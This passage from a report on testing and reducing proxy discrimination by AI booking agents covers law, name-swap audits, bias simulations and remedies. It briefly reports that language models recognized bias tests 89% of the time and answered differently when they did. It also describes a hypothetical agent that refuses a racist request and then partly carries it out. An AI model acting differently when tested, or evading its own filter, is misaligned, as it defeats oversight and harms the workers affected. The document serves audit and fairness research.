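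Biased ratings would pass this test too. In the earlier illustration of two equally skilled groups, the marked-down group would make up about 71% of the cleaners in the lowest tenth of ratings, below the 95% threshold. Yet those ratings produced an impact ratio of 0.49. Auditors can use the test to decide where to look after they find a gap, but a platform can't use it to show that there is no gap.

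### The law as of December 2026

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act covers employment. A worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity, unless it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. Title VII generally doesn't protect independent contractors, including many platform cleaners.

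In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to stop pursuing disparate-impact cases. HUD (2026) proposed removing its own disparate-impact rules and leaving the question to courts. In June, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that the law should reach only practices that suggest intentional discrimination. Employers would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid purpose. The memo doesn't change Title VII, and workers can still sue, as Zheliabovskii (2026) explains in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*.

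In Mobley v. Workday, job applicants are suing a company whose software screens candidates for employers. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that a judge refused to dismiss a claim that the software uses "proxy indicators" of disability, such as gaps in employment. Workday denies the claims and says its technology looks only at qualifications.

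Some states go further, including Illinois, which since January 2026 has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, even when it is unintentional, as the Deliveroo ruling illustrates. The exception is when the rule that causes it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

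The Office of Legal Counsel's main argument against disparate-impact liability is that it pushes employers to make decisions by race to avoid lawsuits. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than another. New Haven, for example, discarded a promotion exam because White firefighters had outscored others. Supporters of liability can cite the Supreme Court's 1971 reasoning that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation. Their case is stronger for software, because an agent that learns from biased ratings may discriminate without any intent that a court could find.

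But the memo also treats employment decisions based on customers' racial preferences as intentional discrimination. A worker could argue that a platform makes such decisions when it keeps ranking people by ratings it knows are biased.

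## How can an agent be tested for indirect discrimination?

Booking records can show that Black cleaners get fewer jobs, but they usually can't show why, because the cleaners differ in many ways at once and the agent's earlier decisions helped create some of those differences. In an experiment, a tester invents the cleaners, changes one thing about them, and keeps everything else the same. Any consistent change in the bookings must then come from that one thing.

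Records are most misleading when discrimination affects who appears in them. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows this with police data, which cover only the people officers stopped. If officers stop White people only when they seem dangerous but stop Black people more readily, the White people in the data will be more dangerous on average. Equal use of force against both groups would then look fair, although the Black people had given less reason for it. For New York between 2003 and 2013, an analysis that ignored this problem would attribute the handcuffing of about 10,000 Black and Hispanic people to racial bias. Knox and colleagues estimate about 56,000, using assumptions that are hard to verify. Adding control variables often can't remove the error.

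The same thing could happen on a cleaning platform. Suppose the agent offers work to White cleaners whose messages to customers seem polite, but only to Black cleaners whose messages seem excellent. If the platform keeps records only of cleaners who got offers, the Black cleaners in those records will be better on average and may get more repeat bookings. The agent will look fair, or even biased against White cleaners. Counting every eligible cleaner would expose the gap in offers, but it wouldn't show whether the agent was reacting to names, messages or something else.

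### Changing only the name

A paired test gives a system two cases that differ only in a signal of the protected trait. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran one on 14 language models, using 6,006 real American job postings and 24,024 pairs of invented applicants. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The model answered yes or no on whether to call each applicant.

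GPT-3.5, from 2023, said yes only to the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only to the Black-named applicant in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. That is larger than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment measured among real employers. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such a gap, using only the pairs in which the two answers differ:

χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

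Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favored Black-named applicants, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no significant gap. GPT-3.5 also favored men, while 10 of the 12 later models tested for gender bias favored women.

An average can also hide how often a name matters. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%), but its net gap was only 3 points because most of the differences canceled out. Some of these differences may have been noise. Gao and colleagues set the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and treated the answers as deterministic. But in *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a model given the same request three times at temperature zero returned two different decisions.

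### AgentFairBench

Morla and colleagues designed their benchmark to account for this noise. They wrote 48 short profiles of job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, with no name, pronoun, age, location or other demographic clue. They then presented each profile under six names, one for each combination of race or ethnicity (White, Black or Hispanic) and gender (male or female). The model made a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to interview the applicant, and gave a score.

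The researchers also varied how much the prompt asked the model to act like an agent:

- It decided directly.
- It reasoned step by step before deciding.
- It simulated a debate between an advocate and a skeptical reviewer.
- It could say that it wanted one more piece of information, then decided anyway.

The researchers included a control prompt about as long as the step-by-step one, but without the request for reasoning, to check whether length alone changed the answers. They collected 7,909 decisions from three Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Llama 3.1 8B. They sent identical requests two or three times, and Haiku changed its score on about two-thirds of the repeats.

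That variation can make an unbiased agent look biased if a test compares the difference between the highest and lowest of a profile's six scores with the difference between two identical runs. Six random numbers spread out more than two do. If you roll two dice, they differ by 1.9 on average, but if you roll six, the highest and lowest differ by 4.1 on average.

The general formula for the expected spread of k scores is

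E[R_k] = ∫ [1 − F(x)^k − (1 − F(x))^k] dx

F(x) is the probability that one score is at most x. The expression in brackets is the probability that x falls between the lowest and highest scores, and integrating it over all x gives the average spread. For normally distributed noise, the average spread is 2.534 standard deviations for six scores and 1.128 for two. The spread for six scores is therefore 2.25 times the spread for two, even when names have no effect.

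Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an earlier draft, where they interpreted a ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity. Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If each of a model's answers has an independent 10% chance of being yes, two answers will differ in 18% of cases, but six answers will not all match in 47%.

The remedy is to compare the spread of scores across the six names with the spread of six scores from repeated identical requests. With the faulty comparison, 32 of 40 combinations of model, task and prompt exceeded the noise level. Correcting it reduced that number to 10. Most of those 10 came from a model whose scores barely varied between runs, which makes the ratio of the two spreads unreliable.

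A small bias can be consistent without widening the spread much. To look for such a bias, the researchers shuffled the names within each profile 10,000 times and checked how often the groups' average scores were as far apart as in the real data. After correction for the number of tests, four of 34 combinations showed a significant difference, all in hiring. In all four, White men's names had the lowest average, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest group's on a 100-point scale. In one, Sonnet advanced 50% of applicants with White men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names, an impact ratio of 0.77.

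The shuffling test doesn't establish which group is worst off, so the direction of the effect is less certain than its existence. Two more combinations just missed statistical significance, and in one of them Black men's names ranked last, with the widest gap in the study. The more agent-like prompts didn't consistently increase the disparities.

That last result is weak evidence about agents that act over several steps, because every condition used a single model call. One model generated both sides of the debate, and its requests for more information went unanswered. A booking agent takes several real steps, and bias could enter at any of them.

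### When the model recognizes the test

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reused some of these profiles in 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated candidates one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In hiring, the models rated Black-named applicants 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, which was not significant after correction. This difference is in the same direction as the AgentFairBench results, so any name bias these newer models have in hiring is probably small.

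The ranking test also exposed a weakness in simple paired tests. When four candidates' profiles differed only in name, or only in a hobby or neighborhood, the models ranked them as tied every time. When asked what such a request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. A tie between otherwise identical candidates therefore doesn't show how a model would treat people who differ in ordinary ways.

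To disguise the test, Vohra and Ravikiran ranked candidates of different quality and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position. The models then identified a bias test unprompted only 2% of the time. A booking test can use the same disguise, with cleaners who differ in price, experience and distance.

### Why changing names misses proxies

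A paired test changes a cleaner's name and keeps their ratings, address and work history the same. This isolates the effect of the name, but it can miss indirect discrimination, which may disadvantage cleaners through those other facts.

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, developed a method called an iterated audit to measure both. In one experiment, a language model wrote recommendation letters for invented applicants with male or female names, and its wording differed by gender. Real hiring managers then judged applications from three sets:

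- Set A had male names and letters written for men.
- Set B had female names and letters written for men.
- Set C had female names and letters written for women.

Comparing A with B measures the effect of the name, and comparing B with C measures the effect of the letters. Managers assigned wages 21% higher to set A than to set C, but the difference between A and B was insignificant. An ordinary paired test, which changes only the name, would therefore have missed nearly all of the discrimination.

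The other experiment sent applications to car businesses. Among applicants without work experience, the callback rate was 13 percentage points higher for White names than for Black names. Among experienced applicants, the gap was 4 points. But discrimination at the first stage would also leave fewer Black applicants with experience to list, and experience raised the callback rate by 10 points. Combining these effects, Bohren and colleagues calculated that the name accounted for only about half of the discrimination in the second round.

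The same three sets would work for a booking agent. Take the earlier illustration in which customers mark Black cleaners down by 0.05 stars and the agent books the top fifth by rating alone:

| Set | Name | Ratings | Share booked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | White | As White cleaners receive them | 26.8% |
| B | Black | As White cleaners receive them | 26.8% |
| C | Black | 0.05 stars lower for equal work | 13.2% |

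A test that changes only names compares set A with set B and shows no difference, because the whole gap lies between B and C. To build set C, however, the tester has to know how biased the ratings are, which takes separate evidence, such as ratings of equally good work.

### A test for a booking agent

A platform could test a copy of its agent, connected to invented cleaners and a calendar that makes no real bookings. The agent should run its normal searches and tools, unlike the models in AgentFairBench. Researchers have already used most of the methods below on résumés or AI assistants, but some combinations are new proposals:

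| Part of the test | Published use | New proposal for booking agents |
|---|---|---|
| Change the cue | Labels, names, dialects and hobbies, mostly in separate studies | Try labels, names and proxies on one agent |
| Remove signals | One at a time or in a fixed order | Remove every combination |
| Plant a bias | Lower scores for certain names | Lower scores for a proxy |
| Repeat runs | Identical requests to language models | None needed |
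| Simulate many rounds | Assistants that remember conversations | Let each booking affect later ones |
| Cross past bookings with a refused request | None known | The whole design |

The tester runs the same bookings with each cleaner's race stated, then suggested by a name, then suggested only by proxies such as neighborhood and writing style. A run without any of these cues serves as the baseline.

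Results with one cue don't predict results with another. In the hidden-label experiment described earlier, most models became less favorable when they had to deduce someone's identity. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite for dialect, with more bias when the dialect was named. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), switching the cue from names to dialect produced penalties almost everywhere. All 19 models rated writers of African American English as less hireable, and the difference was significant for 14 of them.

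Deleting group labels may be enough if the agent treats groups differently only when it reads a label. But if it still treats them differently when it sees only proxies, deleting labels and names won't remove the difference.

**Remove signals singly and together.** When two signals carry the same information, removing either one may change little. Suppose an agent books White cleaners more often than equally good Black cleaners, by these margins:

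| Signals available to the agent | Gap in booking rates |
|---|---|
| Name and address | 10 points |
| Name only | 9 points |
| Address only | 9 points |
| Neither | 1 point |

A tester who removes one signal at a time would find that each accounts for only 1 point. A tester who removes the name and then the address would attribute 8 of the 9 points to the address, and one who removes them in the opposite order would attribute 8 to the name. Only the full table shows that either signal is sufficient.

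Studies of résumés suggest that this matters in practice. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) removed hobbies, volunteering, activities and languages from résumés, in that order. A model's ability to identify ethnicity stayed high until languages were removed, then fell from 0.97 to 0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so languages seemed to be the main signal in those résumés. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave every applicant the same language and varied only a few sentences about community activities and interests. The models still identified the applicant's background 76% of the time. The studies covered different countries and groups, but they show that languages aren't the only sufficient signal.

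Six signals, such as names, photos, addresses, writing style, ratings and past bookings, give 2⁶ = 64 combinations to test. Software can feasibly test them all, though the tester could start by removing pairs of signals. Shuffling a signal among the cleaners is better than leaving it blank, because a gap in the profile can itself affect the choice. Chen and Xiao's models preferred résumés with a completed section of additional information to those without one.

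The tester should measure bookings as well as whether the agent can guess race, because recognizing race may have little effect on the agent's decisions. The models in Chen and Xiao's study often recognized an applicant's background, but the average difference in suitability scores between minority and Anglo applicants was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

If a test finds nothing, either the agent is fair or the test is too weak. To find out, the tester can **plant a known bias** by lowering one group's scores, then check whether the test reports it. AgentFairBench's software must detect the gap when a fake model takes 25 points off Black women's scores, and must report no gap for a fake model that ignores names.

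A 25-point penalty is easy to find, so detecting one is little evidence that a test can detect the effects of 1 to 3 points that the benchmark reported in real models. Vohra and Ravikiran planted biases of several sizes in their rankings. They measured a shift of 0.50 positions as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the margin of error for the smaller shift included zero. A platform should therefore plant the smallest bias it would want to correct.

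To check for indirect discrimination, the tester could lower the score of everyone from one neighborhood instead of everyone in one group. A name-only test should miss this bias, and the test with realistic addresses should catch it. If both miss it, the tester has probably made the invented addresses too similar.

**Tests should repeat runs and rotate the order.** Repeating identical requests shows how much the agent's responses vary on their own. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles with three runs each. In their simulations, this design had a 97% chance of detecting a penalty half as large as the standard deviation between identical runs.

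The order in which candidates are listed can also affect the agent's choice, and the effect differs between tests. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the first candidate had a slight advantage. In *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), four open models all picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. Because a tester can't assume which position helps, each group of cleaners should appear equally often in each position.

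Roy and colleagues also found that a model's scores can change when its yes-or-no decisions do not. When they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, one model's average score fell from 72 to 59.5, but it still shortlisted the résumé every time. So a tester should record the agent's scores or full ranking as well as the final booking.

Testers need to consider ties more carefully in scheduling than in hiring. When Chen and Xiao forced models to choose between equally qualified applicants, they got an impact ratio of 0.39. The disparity disappeared when they allowed ties, so they consider it an artifact of the test. But a booking agent often has to choose between two equally good cleaners, and how it breaks the tie determines who gets paid. The tester should allow tied scores to see whether the agent rates the groups equally, then check separately who gets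 the booking.

To see whether the agent makes a disparity grow, a tester can simulate a year of bookings in which each job adds to a cleaner's history and ratings. A single booking can't show this. If the simulated customers rate everyone fairly, any systematic gap must come from the agent or from the histories it started with. The tester can then add customers who rate one group unfairly low to measure how much the agent magnifies their bias.

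One simulation isn't enough, because early luck can have lasting effects. For example, an unbiased agent might give each job to one of two equally large groups, with a probability equal to that group's share of past bookings. If each group starts with one booking, every long-run split of the bookings is equally likely, as in Pólya's urn. The impact ratio ends up below 0.8 in about 89% of simulations, and each group has the lower share in about half of those.

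The tester should therefore run hundreds of simulations and check whether the same group usually loses. If both groups lose equally often, the agent doesn't favor either one. Deploying it could still be a bad idea, because the real platform runs only once and may leave one group at a lasting disadvantage.

### Crossing past bookings with a refused request

None of these steps tests a request filter directly. To do that, the tester can vary whether past bookings show the customer avoiding Black cleaners and whether the customer has asked the agent to avoid them.

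Suppose ten Black and ten White cleaners are free on Thursday, and their quality, prices and distances are balanced across runs. An agent that ignores race should book a Black cleaner about 50% of the time. Every customer has had 12 previous assignments, six with Black cleaners and six with White ones, and has canceled six of them. A customer with an avoiding history canceled all six assignments with Black cleaners, while a customer with a neutral history canceled three from each group. The number of cancellations therefore can't explain a difference in how often the agent books Black cleaners for the two types of customer.

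Half of the customers simply ask for a cleaner on Thursday morning. The others first ask for no Black cleaners, and the agent refuses. They then make the same neutral request as everyone else. Combining the two histories with the two kinds of conversation gives four conditions. The percentages below are invented results, showing how often the agent books a Black cleaner:

| Pattern | Neutral history, no explicit request | Avoiding history, no explicit request | Neutral history, refused request | Avoiding history, refused request |
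|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| History only | 50% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Refused request only | 50% | 50% | 35% | 35% |
| Both | 50% | 30% | 35% | 15% |
| Refusal cancels history | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Low everywhere | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

If neither the history nor the request matters, the agent passes, provided that the test can detect a planted bias of a reasonable size.

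If only the cancellation history affects the assignments, the agent has learned from the cancellations to avoid Black cleaners. The filter correctly refuses the explicit request, but the customer still gets a Black cleaner only 30% of the time. This is the clearest evidence that an agent can discriminate despite its filter. The platform would need to change how the agent learns from cancellations.

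If only the refused request lowers the rate, the agent refuses the request and then partly carries it out. The refused message probably remains in the conversation that the model reads when it chooses a cleaner. Running the selection in a new conversation without that message would test this explanation. If both the history and the refused request lower the rate, the platform has to fix both.

Refusing the request could also make the agent more careful, so that it stops following the customer's history. The effect of history is then 30 − 50 = −20 points without an explicit request and 50 − 50 = 0 with one. The difference between these effects, called the interaction, is 20 points. The agent treats Black cleaners fairly only when the customer makes an openly racist request, so a tester who tried only explicit requests would conclude that it was safe.

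If the rate is low in all four conditions, the cause is probably something other than the customer's behavior, such as biased ratings or the way the agent searches for cleaners. The tester would then go back to removing signals.

Several additions would make the results easier to interpret:

- Running the explicit requests with the filter switched off would show what the filter prevents. Suppose a customer with an avoiding history then gets a Black cleaner 0% of the time, compared with 30% when the filter is on. The filter would have prevented 30 points of a 50-point shortfall.
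- A refusal unrelated to race, such as declining to arrange an undeclared cash payment, would show whether any refusal changes the agent's choice.
- Repeating the design with customers who avoid White cleaners would show whether the agent learns both kinds of avoidance equally well.
- Hiding names and photos would show whether the agent can carry an avoiding history over to new cleaners through proxies alone.

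The interaction is harder to measure than the difference between two conditions because it combines the random error of four. With 400 independent runs in each condition and rates near 50%, the margin of error is about 7 points for the difference and 10 points for the interaction. The tester should vary the invented cleaners and customers between runs, since 400 repeats of one case would mostly measure how the agent handles that case.

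The design measures how the agent responds to a type of customer, but not how common that type is. If 5% of a platform's customers have histories of avoiding Black cleaners, and the agent books Black cleaners 20 percentage points less often for them, the effect on all bookings is 0.05 × 20 = 1 percentage point. The platform needs its own records to find out whether the true share is closer to 1% or 30%.

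## What reduces proxy discrimination in a scheduling agent?

A platform that finds a disparity in its agent's bookings can change what the agent maximizes, hide data from it, correct the data, or look for another model that works as well but produces a smaller disparity. The right choice depends on what causes the disparity. Nearly every remedy requires the platform to know people's protected traits at some stage, which critics consider discrimination itself.

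### Changing the objective

A fairness constraint limits how far apart the groups' selection rates can be. A penalty allows any gap but lowers the agent's score as the gap grows. If M is the mean rating of the cleaners whom the agent books, and s₁ and s₂ are the groups' selection rates, the two versions are:

- Constraint: maximize M, subject to |s₁ − s₂| ≤ ε
- Penalty: maximize M − λ|s₁ − s₂|

The platform chooses ε, the largest gap it will accept, or λ, the weight it gives to the gap. It could also constrain the impact ratio.

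In the earlier illustration, two equally large groups had ratings with a standard deviation of 0.10 stars, and one group's mean was 0.05 stars lower. Suppose the means are 4.80 and 4.75, and the agent books the top 20%. The last column assumes that the whole rating gap comes from customers' bias:

| Rule | Favored group booked | Marked-down group booked | Impact ratio | Change in mean rating | Change in true quality |
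|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ratings | 26.8% | 13.2% | 0.49 | none | none |
| Penalty with λ = 0.031 | 23.5% | 16.5% | 0.70 | −0.001 | +0.003 |
| Impact ratio of at least 0.8 | 22.2% | 17.8% | 0.80 | −0.002 | +0.004 |
| Top 20% of each group | 20% | 20% | 1.00 | −0.004 | +0.004 |

Equal selection rates lower the mean rating of the booked cleaners by only about 0.004 stars, because the rule changes only close decisions. With 500 cleaners in each group, 34 of the 200 bookings move from one group to the other. The cleaners who lose bookings have ratings between 4.86 and 4.88, and those who gain them have ratings between 4.83 and 4.86. The first reductions in the gap in selection rates lower the mean rating least, so the penalty in the table closes half the gap with a quarter of the drop in rating.

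If the rating gap is pure bias, equal rates raise true quality by about as much as they lower the mean rating, because the agent stops passing over better cleaners. If the gap reflects a real difference in skill, quality falls by 0.004 stars. If half of the gap is bias, quality hardly changes. However, the fall in mean rating grows quickly with the size of the gap, and equal rates would lower the mean by 0.058 stars if the gap were 0.20 stars.

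The main objection is that equal rates may be the wrong goal. If one group more often holds a certificate that the job requires, strictly requiring equal rates would make the agent book people without the certificate or leave jobs unfilled. A penalty for unequal rates is more flexible, but somebody still has to decide how many stars to give up for a smaller gap.

If the predictions are accurate, Shanklin and colleagues recommend keeping them and changing the objective the scheduler optimizes. If the predictions are poor, it is better to fix the prediction model. At the clinic, changing the objective worked better than removing data. An agent that schedules cleaners may need a better prediction model instead, since the ratings it uses can be poor measures of quality.

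They also suggest quotas. If 30% of patients are Black, the scheduler could consider only schedules that give Black patients at least 20% of the good slots and other patients at least 60%. The optimizer could then assign the remaining fifth freely, but if Black patients received only their minimum, their chance of a good slot would be 0.58 times that of other patients.

A quota can be based on a category other than race. Shanklin and colleagues propose reserving a fifth of the good slots for the third of patients with the highest predicted risk of missing their appointment. A cleaning platform could similarly reserve some bookings for newcomers, which would also keep early luck from affecting who gets work for years. Such quotas help a racial group only to the extent that race correlates with the category they use.

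The best evidence from a booking platform concerns ranking by sex. Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, had 1,079 online participants act as customers and choose workers from Taskrabbit lists of seven men and three women. One version used a fair re-ranking algorithm called Det-Greedy. It fills the list from the top with the highest-scoring worker available, while keeping each sex close to a target share at every point, here 42% for women. The table shows the percentage of participants' first choices who were women:

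| Job | Taskrabbit's order | Random order | Fair re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |

Random order produced at least half of the improvement for every job, so much of the benefit came from removing the advantage men had from being near the top of the list. The researchers had deliberately picked lists in which most of the women ranked low, so the gains on a typical list would probably be smaller.

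Re-ranking also couldn't make customers choose women. For moving jobs, women still received only 12.3% of first choices from a re-ranked list where the men had much more experience. Sühr and colleagues conclude that re-ranking helps less where customers persistently prefer one sex or where the workers' profiles differ. If an agent chooses the worker instead of the customer, a constraint on the agent would affect bookings more directly.

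### Withholding data

Hiding a signal works when the agent relied on it heavily and has no good substitute, as when British insurers removed sex from their price formulas. It fails when other data carry the same information, as with Facebook's Special Ad Audiences. Hiding a signal can also widen a gap if that signal was offsetting another one, as when the shopping assistants couldn't see users' jobs. It can also make predictions less accurate, as it did at the clinic.

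A more radical approach is to hide everything about the person. *Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a buyer's AI agent that shops through its own account, pays with a single-use card and has the goods sent to a parcel locker, so the seller can't connect the purchase to the buyer or to the buyer's other purchases. Ordinary unawareness removes only one trait, but this arrangement also removes its proxies, so the seller has to treat the buyer like every other anonymous buyer.

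The same anonymity makes discrimination harder to prove. A customer who alleges unequal treatment normally has to identify someone similar who was treated better. A disparate-impact claim requires data on each group's outcomes, which a seller doesn't have if all its customers use anonymous agents. American courts also require a complaint to contain enough facts to make discrimination plausible before the customer can demand the company's records. Mukherjee and Chang point out that the customer may need those records to learn those facts.

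The lost evidence of proxy discrimination matters mainly if the concealment is incomplete, because a seller who knows nothing about the buyer has nothing to discriminate on. But they acknowledge that device fingerprints, payment data or a delivery address could still reveal the buyer, who would then face discrimination without the means to prove it. Anonymity also doesn't stop a neutral rule from hurting one group more than others. For example, a platform that offered its cheapest slots only on Saturdays would disadvantage observant Jewish customers without identifying any of them.

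People with money and technical skill would probably get anonymous agents first, leaving everyone else exposed. Mukherjee and Chang therefore suggest public provision or subsidies. To preserve some evidence, they also suggest that companies supplying the agents keep records that only a court could unlock. But sellers may refuse to deal with anonymous agents, and Mukherjee and Chang think current American law generally allows this.

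Hiding the customer's identity suits online shopping better than home cleaning. A cleaner needs the customer's address, and hiding it does nothing for cleaners whom the agent ranks unfairly. If cleaners hid their own records, they would look like newcomers and lose the benefit of their good reviews. The customer's agent also still knows who the customer is, so an agent that has read the customer's inbox could steer them based on their wealth before the seller sees anything.

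### Correcting the data

The most direct remedy for wrong ratings is to correct them. In the illustration, adding 0.05 stars to every rating in the marked-down group makes the agent book the same people as it would by taking the top 20% of each group. Adding 0.025 stars has the same effect as the penalty with λ = 0.031. But a correction is justified by how far off the ratings were, while a constraint on selection rates is justified as a goal for the outcome. If the groups also differed in skill, a correct adjustment would leave a gap in selection rates that requiring equal rates would remove.

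The platform has to measure the bias accurately. If it added 0.10 stars when customers' bias had lowered ratings by only 0.05, the impact ratio would return to 0.49 with the groups reversed. The platform could estimate the bias by having inspectors grade photos of finished rooms without knowing who cleaned them, then comparing their grades with customers' ratings. But inspections cost money, and photos don't show whether a cleaner was late or rude.

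A platform can sometimes prevent racial bias in its ratings without adjusting anyone's score by race, for example by replacing stars with a thumbs up or down, or with specific yes-or-no questions.

Review counts may need correcting as well as ratings. Sühr and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Hannák and colleagues, which found that women on Taskrabbit received fewer reviews than equally experienced men. An agent that rewards the number of reviews would therefore favor men even if every review were fair.

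Correcting the data does little to help when the data are already accurate. Patients did miss the appointments in the clinic's records, and a courier who observes the Sabbath isn't available on Saturday. Altering these records would only make the platform's predictions worse, but the platform can help people overcome the obstacle or stop penalizing them for it.

A business that says it wants satisfied customers, rather than good cleaning as such, has a weak defense where the law forbids employers to act on customers' racial preferences.

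### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Two models can be equally accurate overall but make different mistakes, and so select different people. This is called model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that developers can therefore almost certainly find a model with the same accuracy and less disparity than the one they started with. A basic search has four steps:

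1. Train many models, changing the random starting point or the sample of training data.
2. Discard those that aren't accurate enough for the business.
3. Measure each remaining model's gap in selection rates on data that it didn't train on.
4. Choose the model with the smallest gap.

In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), Hays, Laufer and colleagues trained about 4 million small models on income, employment and mortgage data. Models produced by the same procedure often differed by about 20% in disparity but usually by less than 5% in accuracy. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percent on average. Training all 4 million would have cost about $165 on rented computers.

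That 20% is the difference between the best and worst models, so a platform that starts with a typical model would gain less. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, measured the gain more directly by choosing the best of 100 models and testing it on new data. On the income data, the gap in selection rates fell by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees, by 1.7 for logistic regression and by 0.6 to 1.0 for random forests, which combine many trees. Their measure of accuracy rose by more than a point for the random forests and fell by nearly two for logistic regression.

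On a smaller set of German credit data, the search did not significantly reduce disparity. On new data, the chosen model was the least discriminatory of the 100 only about 1% of the time, no better than picking one at random. There was little disparity to remove and too little data to tell the models apart. A small cleaning platform could have the same problem.

Skeptics object that a company could keep searching forever and still face a lawsuit over a better model that it missed. Hays and colleagues answer with a stopping rule. If U_τ is the disparity of the chosen model after τ attempts, b the value of reducing disparity by one unit and c the cost of training another model, the company can stop when

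b × E[U_τ − U_τ₊₁] ≤ c

The left side is the expected benefit of training one more model. Suppose a company values each percentage point reduction in disparity at $1,000 and pays $10 to train a model. It can stop once it expects another model to reduce the disparity by 0.01 percentage points or less. The company can't know the expected reduction, but the method calculates an upper limit on it that holds with high probability, and the company could show that limit to a court.

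The rule covers repeated runs of one training procedure. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes also comparing different families of models. When Hays and colleagues trained models with a limit on the selection gap, disparities were lower overall but still varied enough to make a search worthwhile. A platform that rents a language model can't retrain it, but could compare many versions of its prompt in the same way.

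However, measurements on old data can't show which model is better. Laufer and colleagues prove that, if no two applicants are identical, someone can always construct a rule with perfect accuracy on one dataset and no disparity on another. Such a rule could store the right answers for applicants in the first dataset and accept everyone in the second. Courts would therefore have to check a proposed alternative's scores and also judge whether it is reasonable.

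The more serious limitation for a booking agent is that both studies take the outcome to be predicted as given. If that outcome is a biased rating, the second step discards models that predict good cleaning but not customers' prejudice. In the illustration, the agent has only the rating, so every model that puts higher-rated cleaners first books the same people. A search has no alternatives to choose from until the platform adds better data or changes the objective.

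### Who needs to know a cleaner's race

These remedies use protected traits at different stages:

| Remedy | When the platform needs to know race |
|---|---|
| Clearer rating questions | To check whether they helped |
| Search for a less discriminatory model | While choosing the model |
| Penalty on the model during training | While training it |
| Separate cutoffs for each group | For every booking |

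Critics have the strongest case against the last of these, separate cutoffs. A White cleaner rated 4.87 loses a job to a Black cleaner rated 4.84, and would have kept it if he were Black. If customers' racial bias lowered the Black cleaner's rating by 0.05 stars, she is the better cleaner. But if the platform has only assumed that bias, he can reasonably say that the platform discriminated against him.

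The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*, saying that it will no longer pursue disparate-impact claims. Like the Office of Legal Counsel, it objects that such claims push businesses to balance results by race, and adds that racial gaps can arise from innocent private decisions. It also condemns estimating race from surnames and addresses, citing criticism of the method's high error rates for minorities. In announcing the policy, the FTC called even "race-based analysis of outcomes" pernicious.

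Defenders reply that nobody can find or fix a disparity without that analysis. Shanklin and colleagues argue that ignoring race helps keep existing racism in place because it also means ignoring the signs of racism. The clinic's schedules support this argument in practice, since the race-aware objective worked better than the race-unaware one. The FTC says courts can detect intentional discrimination behind a neutral excuse, but an optimizer may discriminate without any intent.

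The critics' best point is that a disparity alone doesn't show which remedy is justified, or whether any is. That is a good reason to look for the cause before adjusting individual scores, but it doesn't justify leaving the disparity unmeasured. Measuring also creates a privacy risk, because a file of cleaners' races could leak or be misused. A platform can reduce that risk by asking only a sample of cleaners for their race. Estimating race avoids asking anyone, but it still creates sensitive data, some of it wrong.

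Legal pressure to search for better models has also weakened. In April 2026, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau completed a rule ending its use of disparate impact in lending (Bloomberg Government, *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, 2026). Two organizations sued in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep their own strict rules (American Banker, *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*).

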